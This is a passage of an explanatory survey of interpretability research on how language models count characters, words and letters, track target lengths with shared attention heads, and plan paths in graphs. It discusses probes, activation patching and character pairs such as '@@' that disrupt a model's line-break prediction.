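After the model's first two layers, a linear probe could recover the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six directions account for 95% of the variation among the averages, and in the first three, the curve looks like a helix.

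Ten features each cover a stretch of the curve. Two are active at the word "called", one that fires mainly at counts of about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The stretches get longer as the count rises, so the model distinguishes high counts less finely than low ones. The count is only approximate, and probes trained to predict it exactly were typically off by about 5 characters.

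A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while all the activations stay about the same size. Giving each of 150 counts its own direction would use up a lot of the residual stream. On a single straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the activations for high counts became very large.

Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the directions that contain it made the model much worse at predicting line breaks, but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. The researchers also edited the count in the aluminum example by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six directions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

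### Estimating the count from the number of tokens

Attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLP blocks do. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

These heads estimate the count without adding up every token's exact length. At the start of a line, a head attends almost entirely to the previous line break. After a few tokens, it begins to spread its attention over the recent text. The attention remaining on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains, and a token averages between four and five characters. The head then adjusts its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than usual.

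One head, for example, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, and while it does, it supports counts of 5 to 20. After that, it supports a count of about 40, the length of eight five-character tokens. Short tokens shift this estimate down and long tokens shift it up. If the tokenizer split the unfinished line in the example into eight tokens, the head would start from 40, close to the true count of 42.

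Other heads make similar estimates at different distances from the line break, and heads in the second layer refine the first layer's output. The result is accurate enough to place a line break, though this doesn't mean that a model can state a correct count when asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way, by combining estimates that are too imprecise on their own.

### Comparing the count with the line width

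Each line-break token encodes the width of the line it ended, on a curve much like the one for the count. The model then has to compare that width with the count. An attention head does this kind of comparison by forming a *query* at the current position and a *key* at each earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

Cosine similarity measures such a match, and is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a line width are most similar when the numbers are equal, but the similarity is then only about 0.25. Inside certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads*, the highest similarity rises to almost 1 and occurs between a count and a slightly larger width. The head has in effect shifted one curve along the other, so it attends strongly to the previous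 line break when the current line is nearly full. Because the shift is always the same size, the head works at any width.

A simplified version with two circles shows how sliding can produce a comparison. Suppose that one circle makes a full turn every 150 characters and the other every 50, and that the head moves the count forward by 8. For a count i and a width k, the match is

cos(360°(i + 8 − k)/150) + cos(360°(i + 8 − k)/50)

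At a count of 42 and a width of 50, both terms are 1 and the match is 2. At a count of 30, the terms are 0.88 and 0.06. The large circle alone would barely distinguish these two counts, and the small circle alone would give the same value for widths of 50 and 100. At a width of 100, the large circle contributes −0.5, which brings the total down to 0.5. This is the same trigonometry as in the Clock algorithm, but it finds a difference instead of a sum. Circles only approximate the model's real curve, though they describe it nearly as well as the best six directions do.

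Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, and each head shifts the curve by a different amount. One head alone gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The other heads respond differently in those two cases, so the set's combined output distinguishes them. Two directions account for 92% of the variation in this combined estimate of the characters remaining. Editing the estimate in these two directions changed the prediction of a line break in the aluminum example.

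### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in directions almost at right angles to each other. These directions work like the axes of a graph. With the space left on one axis and the word's length on the other, a straight diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

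Gurnee and colleagues tested this dividing line on real text. Given one position where a line break belongs and one where it does not, the dividing line ranks the first higher 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicted the wrong next word.

In the aluminum example, the most influential feature fires when the next word would exceed the limit. Its two main inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. Its output makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features do the opposite when a word will just fit.

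The model seems to check mainly whether the word it considers most likely fits on the line. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two sets differed too much for the model to be just transferring to the line break the probability of every word that is too long. The researchers did not study cases where several likely words have different lengths, or where a word consists of several tokens.

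### Character pairs that disrupt the count

The researchers also looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to the characters `@@` instead. These characters mark the start of a block of changes, and a piece of the file can follow them on the same line, so it can make sense to measure the line from there.

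The researchers used this to mislead the model by inserting `@@` into the aluminum example without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended to `@@` as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs reduced the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the most likely token. A few disrupted the prediction much more: `@@`, `>>`, `}}`, `;|`, `||`, two backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of these appear in code or separate one piece of text from another. Repeating the same character within a pair made no clear difference. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

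The marker also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two texts was shorter. The model could judge a text containing `@@` to be shorter than it was, but it chose the other text as shorter if the part after the `@@` was longer than that text. This result is expected if the model restarts its count at the marker, and harder to explain if the marker merely confuses the model.

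The failure comes from a rule that is useful in git diffs; a mechanism trained only on wrapped prose would have no reason to respond to `@@`. Gurnee and colleagues anticipated the failure by studying the heads' other function, which makes the result stronger than an explanation found afterwards. The result is also narrow, because they found the other disruptive pairs by trying many and did not identify the function behind each. They inserted the 180 pairs into a single example, so it is unclear how often ordinary text disrupts the count.

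### The same task in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters, then measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged and how well a linear probe could read the character count at each layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Layer with the best probe | R² at that layer |
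|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |

GPT-2 did far worse, with its four sizes predicting between 12.3% and 19.7% of the line breaks and the best probe reaching an R² of only 0.363. The largest GPT-2 is several times the size of Pythia-410m, so size can't explain the gap, and Sinii and Balagansky attribute it mainly to the training text. A count that a probe can read isn't enough for good line-break prediction either. The probe worked slightly better on the smaller of the two Pythia models, yet that model predicted little more than half as many line breaks as the larger one. The smaller model may be worse at comparing the count with the line width, or at guessing the next word.

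Claude 3.5 Haiku's count was already very accurate in the first two layers, but none of the open models had its best probe there. The open models' curves were also simpler. Three directions accounted for at least 93.9% of the variation in all of them except GPT-2, whereas Claude's curve needed six to reach 95%. Different models may build the count at different speeds, but the experiments also differed, because the open models were given only one line width and Claude was given many.

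Sinii and Balagansky read information from the activations but did not intervene on them. Todd and colleagues intervened on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, where they also found the clearest count at layer 5. At a width of 150 characters, the model's line breaks missed the target by 7.6 characters on average. Removing the three main directions of the count raised the average error to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. So at least one open model depends on its count the way Claude does.

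The model depends less on the helix itself. Todd and colleagues also removed the three directions that best fit an ideal helix, which did little harm on lines of up to 150 characters. Training the model to bring its count closer to an ideal helix reduced its average error, over widths up to 300 characters, from 13.5 to 7.3. But training it to store the count along a straight line worked almost as well, with an error of 7.9. Copying only the improved helix into the original model hardly reduced the error, just as copying sharper circles had barely helped with months.

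The helix could also partly result from the range of counts the researchers chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character length of the lines. When Todd and colleagues included counts up to 300, the curve did not make a second turn, and an ideal helix explained 18% of the variation, down from 69%. The number helix used in addition differs because its circles have fixed periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, however large the numbers get.

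*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such curves from patterns in text. If how often two words occur together depends only on how far apart they are on some scale, such as the calendar, then the words' vectors vary in smooth waves along that scale. Two models, or two tasks in one model, can therefore have similar curves without using the same circuit. Evidence that they share a circuit has to come from the components that read the curves.

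### Counting down to the end of a sentence

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, looked for such components in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When the target was under 11 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly with longer targets, and the median error was still below 4 words at a target of 24 words.

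To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers patched activations between requests that differed only in that length. For example, one request might ask for 12 words and another for 8, with the model starting both sentences with the same seven words. The researchers stopped the longer sentence after its seventh word and replaced the activation at the token "-word" in its request with the one from the 8-word request. This made the model much more likely to write the final word next. The patch worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that, so later tokens must get the target length from "-word" by layer 18.

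In that layer, only three attention heads carried a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to the sentence. One was most active early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards, and one right at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and peaked just before the target length, whatever the target was. Dunefsky and colleagues call them *countdown heads*. Like Claude's boundary heads, they cover different distances from the end and together give a finer estimate than any one alone.

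The evidence for these three heads is less direct than the evidence for the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues selected them by the size of their output and do not report switching them off. A head can write a large vector that has little effect on later layers, so we don't know how much worse the model would be at ending sentences without these heads.

### The same heads in DNA, tables and tweets

The model can also infer an unstated target length. If a text contains two random strings of 30 characters, the model predicts that a third will end at about 30 characters. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this with base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The first two strings in a text had 30, 40 or 50 characters. The researchers took activations from a text with strings of 10 to 24 characters and inserted them at the marks that closed the first two strings. The model then usually predicted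 that the third string would end near the shorter length. It therefore stores the length of each string at the closing mark, much as Claude stores the width of a line at the line break.

The researchers then compared how the countdown heads read these lengths. All three heads use the same keys because Llama-3.1-70B shares one set of keys across each group of eight heads. The researchers collected the keys for base64 strings, DNA sequences and requests of the form "Write a k-word sentence". They matched each length in one task to the length in another task with the most similar key. The matched lengths increased together almost linearly, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

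A straight line means that a fixed conversion rate relates the two tasks. If the rate were, hypothetically, 3 characters per word, the key for a 10-word sentence would resemble the key for a 30-character string. The heads would then use one scale for length, with different units for different tasks. The common unit could be tokens, since one token may cover a whole word or only a few characters of a random string, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

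The heads' keys for target lengths and queries for current positions lie on similar curves. In two of the three heads, a query matches a key best when the position has reached the target, while the third responds earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement in Claude. It is more informative than the shape of the curves alone because it shows how the heads compare the current position with the target.

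Dunefsky and colleagues then searched for other uses in ordinary text. They built probes from the output of layer 18's attention heads one or two words before the end of a requested sentence. They ran these probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and on 5,000 conversations with chatbots. The probes responded strongly near the end of:

- tweets quoted in news articles, which usually have at most 280 characters
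- DNA sequences that follow others of the same length
- SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters
- cells in tables whose columns line up
- numbers rounded to a set number of decimal places
- lists of coin tosses of a stated length.

In a haiku, the probe was active on most tokens and responded most strongly at the line break after the second line. In the article containing tweets, nothing marked where the article's own text ended and a tweet began, so the model had to recognise the tweet before it could predict a length limit.

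These examples show a wide range of possible uses but not how common they are. The researchers used another language model to label the strongest responses and then chose the interesting ones themselves. The probes also read the output of the whole layer, so a strong response doesn't prove that the three countdown heads produced it. Nobody has yet intervened on these heads to test whether the model needs them for tweets, tables and hashes.

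### Borrowing or one general mechanism

Claude's response to `@@` in prose, like its base-ten addition of months, reflects another use of the same circuit. It shows that the counting heads are also used on git diffs, but not that they first formed for that purpose. They seem at least as likely to have formed for wrapped text. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicting line breaks was one of the 400 most prominent skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million weights. The response to `@@` may have formed later, as an exception to measuring from the last line break.

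The countdown heads, by contrast, do nothing in one task that would make sense only in another. They find how far the current position is from a goal, which is the same problem in a table, a DNA sequence and a sentence. For most of these uses, it is therefore more natural to describe them as one general mechanism than as a routine that formed for one task and spread to the rest. Many kinds of training text could have shaped this mechanism at the same time.

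Sentences of a requested length are the most plausible exception. Such requests are presumably rare in ordinary text and much more common in the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, whereas tables, hashes and repeated strings are common from the start. If the three heads already counted down in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which lacks that later training, the model probably reused an existing routine to plan its sentences. Dunefsky and colleagues studied only the version trained on instructions, but Meta has released the base version, so researchers could check this.

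The tasks may also share less than the similar keys suggest. A direct test, like the patches from plain sums into month questions, would be to insert the key for a 10-word sentence at the end of a DNA sequence. If the heads use one scale for both, the model should end the next sequence at the length that the conversion rate gives for 10 words.

Models may also track length in other ways. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found units in the output of the second layer's attention heads that track how much text a model has written. Scaling these units changed the length of the output without making it less informative. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate how many tokens remain in a response when no target length has been set. The estimate normally fell by 0.7 tokens at each step, but it rose by more than 70 on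 average when a model wrote "Wait" and began to revise its reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along the probe's direction lengthened answers to mathematics problems, and pushing in the opposite direction shortened them.

A general countdown mechanism could contribute to this estimate, but it would need a target length, which isn't fixed while a model is still working out a problem. The estimate could instead reflect how much reasoning seems to be left. Patching the countdown heads while a model reasons would help distinguish these possibilities.

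## Counting letters and list items on request

Claude 3.5 Haiku needs only a rough count of characters to break a line in the right place, and it never has to state that count. A question such as "How many r's are in strawberry?" requires an exact number, and the model receives tokens instead of letters. If the tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model has to have learned in training that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. It then has to add these counts and convert the total into the token "3".

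Counting whole words in a list avoids the spelling problem, but many models still miscount when they have to answer immediately. In 2026, several researchers investigated why by examining the internals of open models. Most conclude that the model has the right count but fails to write it. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, and one study reached the opposite conclusion.

### Wrong answers that favour particular numbers

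*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested whether twelve models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families could count how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and the models had to answer in a single forward pass. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models answered 1 almost every time, while the Llama models gave all three answers about equally often.

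Models can be just as rigid when counting words. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list that repeats "apple" ten times. Llama-3.2-1B output 8 and Llama-3.2-3B output 14, and each gave the same answer for several other list lengths. With commas between the words, Llama-3.2-3B output 10.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) compared seven larger models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen2.5-32B did far better on even lengths than on odd ones. These are that model's results for lists of common English words.

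| Words in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |

It often answered with a neighbouring even number, such as 12 for a list of 11. Gemma 2 27B made similar errors, but Llama 3.1-70B nearly always answered too low, and OLMo 2 32B's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-sized numbers. Long or unusual tokens don't explain these errors, because all seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens.

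An older explanation is that models favour numbers common in text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) that language models counted more accurately when the right answer was a number that occurs often in text. This might explain why Qwen2.5-32B answers 12 so readily. Ait Hou and colleagues tested for the effect using 50,000 documents from OLMo's training text. A number's frequency correlated with accuracy at 0.66 overall, but the correlation disappeared for lists of eight or more items. The overall correlation may therefore only reflect that small numbers are both common and easy to count to.

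Instruction tuning also affects these preferences. Before it, Qwen2.5-32B was 47 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 and 14 common words than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. After it, the gap was 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues could not identify what in the training data favours one number over another.

### What a probe can show about the count

The main evidence that models have the right count comes from linear probes. Datta and colleagues trained probes on the last token of a word to predict how often a letter occurs in it. The probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, and they found the right count even when the model answered wrongly. In Ait Hou and colleagues' study, a probe on the last layer found the right number 85 to 96% of the time when the models miscounted, compared with 11 to 26% for always predicting the most common right answer.

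In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, asking it how many animals of one kind a short passage mentioned. Probes predicted the count with an R² above 0.99, but the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time, even when Garcia restricted its answers to digits.

Some of these probes may be detecting token position rather than a count. In Venkatesh's prompts, every additional "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detected only the position of the last token would predict the count perfectly. Ait Hou and colleagues' probes may have the same problem, because their lists used common words, which usually take one token each. Qwen2.5-3B counts ten apples correctly, but when "banana" replaces one of them, it still answers 10 when asked about apples, which matches the length of the list rather than the number of apples. Garcia's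 experiment avoids the problem by varying the length of the passage separately from the number of animals.

A probe can also do part of the counting itself. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, which might add up spelling information that the model stores but never adds up. Many of Garcia's probes read the average activation over the places where the animal appears, so Garcia had already located the animals for them. But Garcia also trained probes at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, and these were about as accurate.

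A probe can have a high R² and still give an imprecise count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records through long texts and used a probe to read the running count at the end of each record. In Qwen3-8B, the probe had an R² of 0.91. But when they assigned each activation to the count whose average activation was closest, they got the right count only 46% of the time in texts with ten records. If the counts from 1 to 10 are equally common, an R² of 0.91 still allows a typical error of about 0.9, which is enough to confuse neighbouring numbers.

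Shan and colleagues also pushed the activations along the direction their probe had found. This did not reliably raise or lower the model's answer, although they tried it on only ten prompts per model. A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can recover the count from the activations, but not that the model's later layers perform that calculation. Moving a count from one context to another is a better test. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual tokens carry count information that can be transferred this way.

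### Late layers and the output stage

If the count is present, something must prevent the model from writing it. Datta and colleagues looked for the cause with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output stage to an intermediate activation to see which token that activation makes most likely. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the probability of the model's wrong answer rose relative to that of the right one, which they call suppression of the right answer.

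That description may be too strong, because they measured the effect only on questions the model got wrong. On those questions, any layer that made the model more confident in its wrong answer would widen the gap between that answer and the right one, even if the right answer had never been ahead. Activation patching gave the description some independent support. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B, restoring one attention head's output from the uncorrupted prompt made the right answer less likely.

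Venkatesh traced the wrong number to a single MLP block in each of the three models that failed to count apples, about 85 to 93% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gives 12 just before this block and 8 just after it. It gives 12 before the block for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so in most cases the block replaced one wrong number with another, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting a correct count.

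Garcia proposes a different cause. The output stage has a fixed vector for each token, and a token's logit measures how far the final activation points along that vector. Suppose that the activation moves a distance d in the direction that represents the count. The logit of a digit then changes by

d × (length of the digit's vector) × cos(angle between the two directions)

At a right angle, changing the count has no effect on the digit's logit. Garcia found cosines of at most 0.032, about what a random direction would give, compared with 0.115 for a probe that predicted the model's own next token. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also trace the failure for single-digit counts to the step that turns the count into output.

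However, the poor alignment can't be the whole explanation. Garcia also tested Qwen3-8B on more varied passages in ordinary language, and it answered 88.7% of them correctly even though the cosine was just as small (0.015). The model must have had some other way to get the count to the output, such as later layers that convert it into a form the output stage can use. It is unclear why this would work for some passages and fail for others.

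Removing a late block could also help distinguish these accounts. If the block overwrites a correct answer, removing it should restore the answer. If the count never reaches the output stage in a readable form, removing a block should help little, and the model would need new connections.

### Attempts to repair the count

| Study | Models | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Llama-3.2-1B | Switch off one late MLP block | None of the wrong answers became right |
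| Venkatesh | Llama-3.2-3B | Replace a late block's output with an average | Answers of 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | Reverse a late block's output and halve it | 20 to 25% of errors on odd lengths corrected |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | The same | 5.5% of errors on odd lengths corrected |
| Garcia | Qwen3-8B | Retrain the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9 | 60.7% correct when only digits are allowed, 0% when the model can write anything |
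| Garcia | Qwen3-8B | Train small additions to the attention weights in every layer | 83.1% correct when the model can write anything |

Llama-3.2-3B gives the best support for the idea that a late block interferes with counting. After the replacement, its answers were no longer stuck at 14, and all of them were within one of the right number. But the average used as the replacement came from lists of different words, and the model answers 11 when such a list has 10 words, so the average itself may have pushed answers towards 11. When Venkatesh switched the block off instead, the model still answered 14 for lists of 10, 12 and 15 words.

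In Qwen2.5-32B, Ait Hou and colleagues' change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. It seems to alter which numbers the model tends to output, and so does little to help it produce the right count. The change also barely worked in Gemma 2 27B, although that model makes similar errors on odd lengths, so similar errors in two models need not have the same cause.

Garcia's first repair, retraining nine output vectors, amounts to training a new probe on the last layer and using it to answer. Its success confirms that the last layer contains the information needed to answer, but does little to explain why the original model fails. The repaired model was right at least 92% of the time when the answer was 1 or 2, but only 31% of the time when it was 7.

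When the repaired model could choose any token, it scored 0% because it still began its answer with something other than a digit, as the original had. On all 600 test questions, the original model's most likely next token was not a digit. Some of the apparent failure to count in these experiments is therefore a failure to answer in the required form. Tripling the length of the digits' vectors, without changing their directions, raised accuracy in this unrestricted setting from 0 to 26.5%.

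Training the attention weights worked much better, and Garcia takes this as evidence that the model had not been sending the count to the right place. But this repair also trains the model on the task, and training other parts helps too. In one comparison, additions to the MLP blocks raised accuracy on freely written answers to 96.0%, while additions to the attention weights reached only 63.5%. Even after the MLP training, the logit lens ranked the right digit only 3,384th in the last layer. These results make it hard to conclude that attention was the original fault, or that the logit lens reliably shows what the model will write.

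### An estimate instead of an exact count

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) argue that a model answering directly has no proper count, so it can't be misreading one. They sent seven recent open models one letter per message and then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. The standard version used 40 letters, and the two counts differed by about four, such as 22 and 18.

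To find out how each letter affected the answer, they coded it as x = +1 for one target letter and −1 for the other, and fitted

preference for the first letter = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

A model that counts gives every letter the same weight. When the models answered directly, they gave the last few letters much more weight than those in the middle, and they were about as reliable as a coin toss. Misreading a correct count would not easily explain the uneven weights, because the answer would still depend only on the totals, not on where the letters appeared.

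Xue and colleagues did not look for a count inside the models, and comparing two letters over 40 messages is a different task from measuring a list, so their result doesn't refute Garcia's probe results. But it shows that in at least one simple counting task, the problem begins well before the output stage.

There are also general reasons why a single forward pass should count imprecisely. The shares of attention that a head gives to all positions add up to 1, so the head computes an average and not a total. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analyse this in a simplified model with one attention layer. Suppose that a head attends to n items and to one marker that gets g times as much attention as a single item. The share of attention on the items is then

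n / (n + g)

With g = 10, going from one item to two raises the share from 0.09 to 0.17, while going from 20 to 21 raises it only from 0.667 to 0.677, a step about seven times smaller. A model can still recover the exact number by magnifying these steps. But in most versions Shaffy and colleagues studied, producing the count as a single quantity requires weights that grow with the longest list the model must handle.

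A model could instead keep a running total, as people do. But a token can't read a total that the previous token is still computing in the same layer, so in the simplest version each item takes another layer. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argued that the transformer architecture alone can't count effectively because it lacks these successive steps. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) found that accuracy fell rapidly as sequences got longer, and suggested that models perform a crude form of *subitising*, recognising a small quantity at a glance.

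Shan and colleagues examined how Qwen3-8B makes such an estimate. When the model has to give a total immediately, certain attention heads at the answer position attend to many of the scattered records at once. Switching off 32 of these heads changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers.

An approximate count would explain much of the disagreement. A probe could read it fairly accurately, but it would give neighbouring numbers similar support, so a preference for 12 could decide between 11 and 12. The strongest evidence against this is that one of Garcia's probes, also in Qwen3-8B, recovered the exact number in over 95% of short passages. Shan and colleagues used texts of about 10,000 tokens, so the count may be exact in a short passage but become approximate in a long text.

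### How written steps change the task

A model that writes its reasoning can list the items before it gives a total. Shan and colleagues compared answers with and without written reasoning in twelve cases, which covered models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, among others. In texts of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Across all their tests with up to 20 records and 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

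Reasoning helps more when the task is harder. Gemma-4-31B counted five records in a short text correctly every time, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised Ministral-3-8B's accuracy from 73.3% to 96.7% on that task, and from 16.7% to 70% when the text had 20,000 tokens. All of these are open models of moderate size.

Listing the items replaces a broad search over all the records with a series of small searches. Just before Qwen3-8B writes an item, certain heads attend mainly to the next record in the text. When Shan and colleagues switched off 128 of these heads, the model's rate of failing to write the correct next item rose by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads. The model then gets the total from the list. Once it had written the list, erasing its activations for the original records left accuracy at 97%, while erasing those for the list reduced accuracy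 to 1%.

The model also has to track its position in the list. Shan and colleagues tested this with unnumbered lists by copying the activations at the end of one record to the end of the record before it. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen3-8B then skipped a record, for example going from the third to the fifth. The researchers interpret this as evidence of an internal counter. But they acknowledge that the copied activations also contain the record itself, so the model may have retrieved whatever follows the record it had last named.

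Training on written lists is enough to produce this mechanism. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers of the same design to count characters in the same scrambled passages of Shakespeare. One learned to list the characters before giving the total and reached 95% accuracy, while the other stayed at 21%. Heads that attend to the next item appeared only in the network that wrote lists. The other network developed heads that attend to many items at once.

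Listing items has its own weakness, because one missed item spoils the total. If each step fails with probability p, the chance of counting N items correctly is

(1 − p)^N

For 20 items, this is 82% if p is 1% and 36% if p is 5%. Finding the next record is harder in a longer text, which would explain why models that reason still lose accuracy there.

The kind of reasoning matters too. When Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B to list the items before answering, accuracy rose to between 98 and 100%, and the difference between odd and even lengths disappeared. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen trained to reason before it answers, got only 45% of the lists of common words right when asked just for the number, compared with 70% for ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers did not tell the reasoning model to list the items, so we don't know whether that would have helped.

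In Xue and colleagues' task, reasoning made the models weight all the letters nearly equally, but they had to recount the letters every time and wrote more for longer sequences. When the models played ten games in a row without reasoning and were told after each one whether they were right, their answers became more confident and less accurate.

Written steps also let a model turn the letters of a word into list items. If it writes "strawberry" as separate letters, each one becomes a visible token. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that found explicit reasoning, rather than larger models or finetuning, reliably makes models count letters correctly.

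Writing partial counts can help a model count a list, even if it doesn't write out every item. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) divided long lists into short parts, which the model counted separately. They found that the count for each part is stored at its last item. Attention heads carry this count to where the model writes it, and the model then adds the partial counts.

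Qwen2.5-32B's results on common words show why this should work. The model got none of its 20 lists of 15 words right, but it was right every time on lists of three and six. Suppose that someone divides a list of 15 words into parts of six, six and three:

1. At the end of the first part, the model has a count of 6, which it writes down.
2. It starts again with the second part and writes another 6.
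3. It writes 3 for the last part.
4. It reads the three numbers it has written and works out 6 + 6 + 3 = 15.

The model never has to tell 15 items from 14 in a single forward pass. It still has to keep the parts separate, and the example assumes that it counts each part as accurately as it would count a separate short list.

When a model counts a list in parts, the last step is an ordinary sum, so the model may well use the same circuit as for any other addition. If it numbers the items instead, it only has to continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, and could use successor heads to do so. In both cases, writing out the steps would let the model count with routines it also uses for other tasks. To test this for addition, researchers could copy the activations that carry the result of a plain sum into the last step of a count done in parts, and see whether the total changes to match.

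## Finding a path through a graph

Writing out steps helps a model even more with finding a path than with counting, because each step of a search depends on the result of the previous one, while the items of a list can be counted in any order.

Researchers usually study search on a *graph*, a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. A *star graph* has a source node in the middle and several branches of equal length. This one has three branches, with node 4 as the source:

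- 4 – 7 – 2 – 9
- 4 – 1 – 8 – 5
- 4 – 3 – 6 – 0

The model receives only a shuffled list of edges, such as "2 9, 4 3, 8 1, 6 0, 4 7, 5 8, 3 6, 4 1, 7 2". If it starts at 4 and the target is 5, it has to name the first node on the path between them. Node 4 shares edges with 7, 1 and 3, and those three edges alone don't show which node leads to 5. The model can work backwards from the target. Node 5 shares an edge with 8, 8 with 1, and 1 with 4, so the answer is 1. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that predicting this single token requires looking ahead along the whole branch.

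The rest of the path is easy because every later node has only one edge onward, and this can spoil the training. Networks normally learn to predict each node with the correct earlier nodes supplied, so they can get every node but the first right by following that edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced the task, called this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues.

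Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks in this way on star graphs with two branches. Accuracy stayed at chance, 50%, however much data they used. When they trained a network to predict the node after next as well, accuracy reached 100%. In a simplified two-layer network trained with this additional prediction, the first layer learned to attend to the target and the second to trace an edge back from it. The shortcut doesn't explain the whole gap, because predicting several nodes ahead also gave better results in most settings on trees that fork at every node, where the shortcut fails.

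### Merging paths

Networks can learn to search many steps ahead if they are trained on suitable examples. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer transformers only on graph search, so any mechanism the networks learned was specific to that task. Each network was given a graph with one-way edges and had to predict the next node on a path from a start node to a goal. Each was trained on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes.

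In graphs with randomly placed edges, one or two steps of lookahead were usually enough, and a network trained on these graphs did poorly on problems that required five. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set, in which problems requiring 1 to 20 steps of lookahead were equally common at each length. The network trained on this set was nearly perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested.

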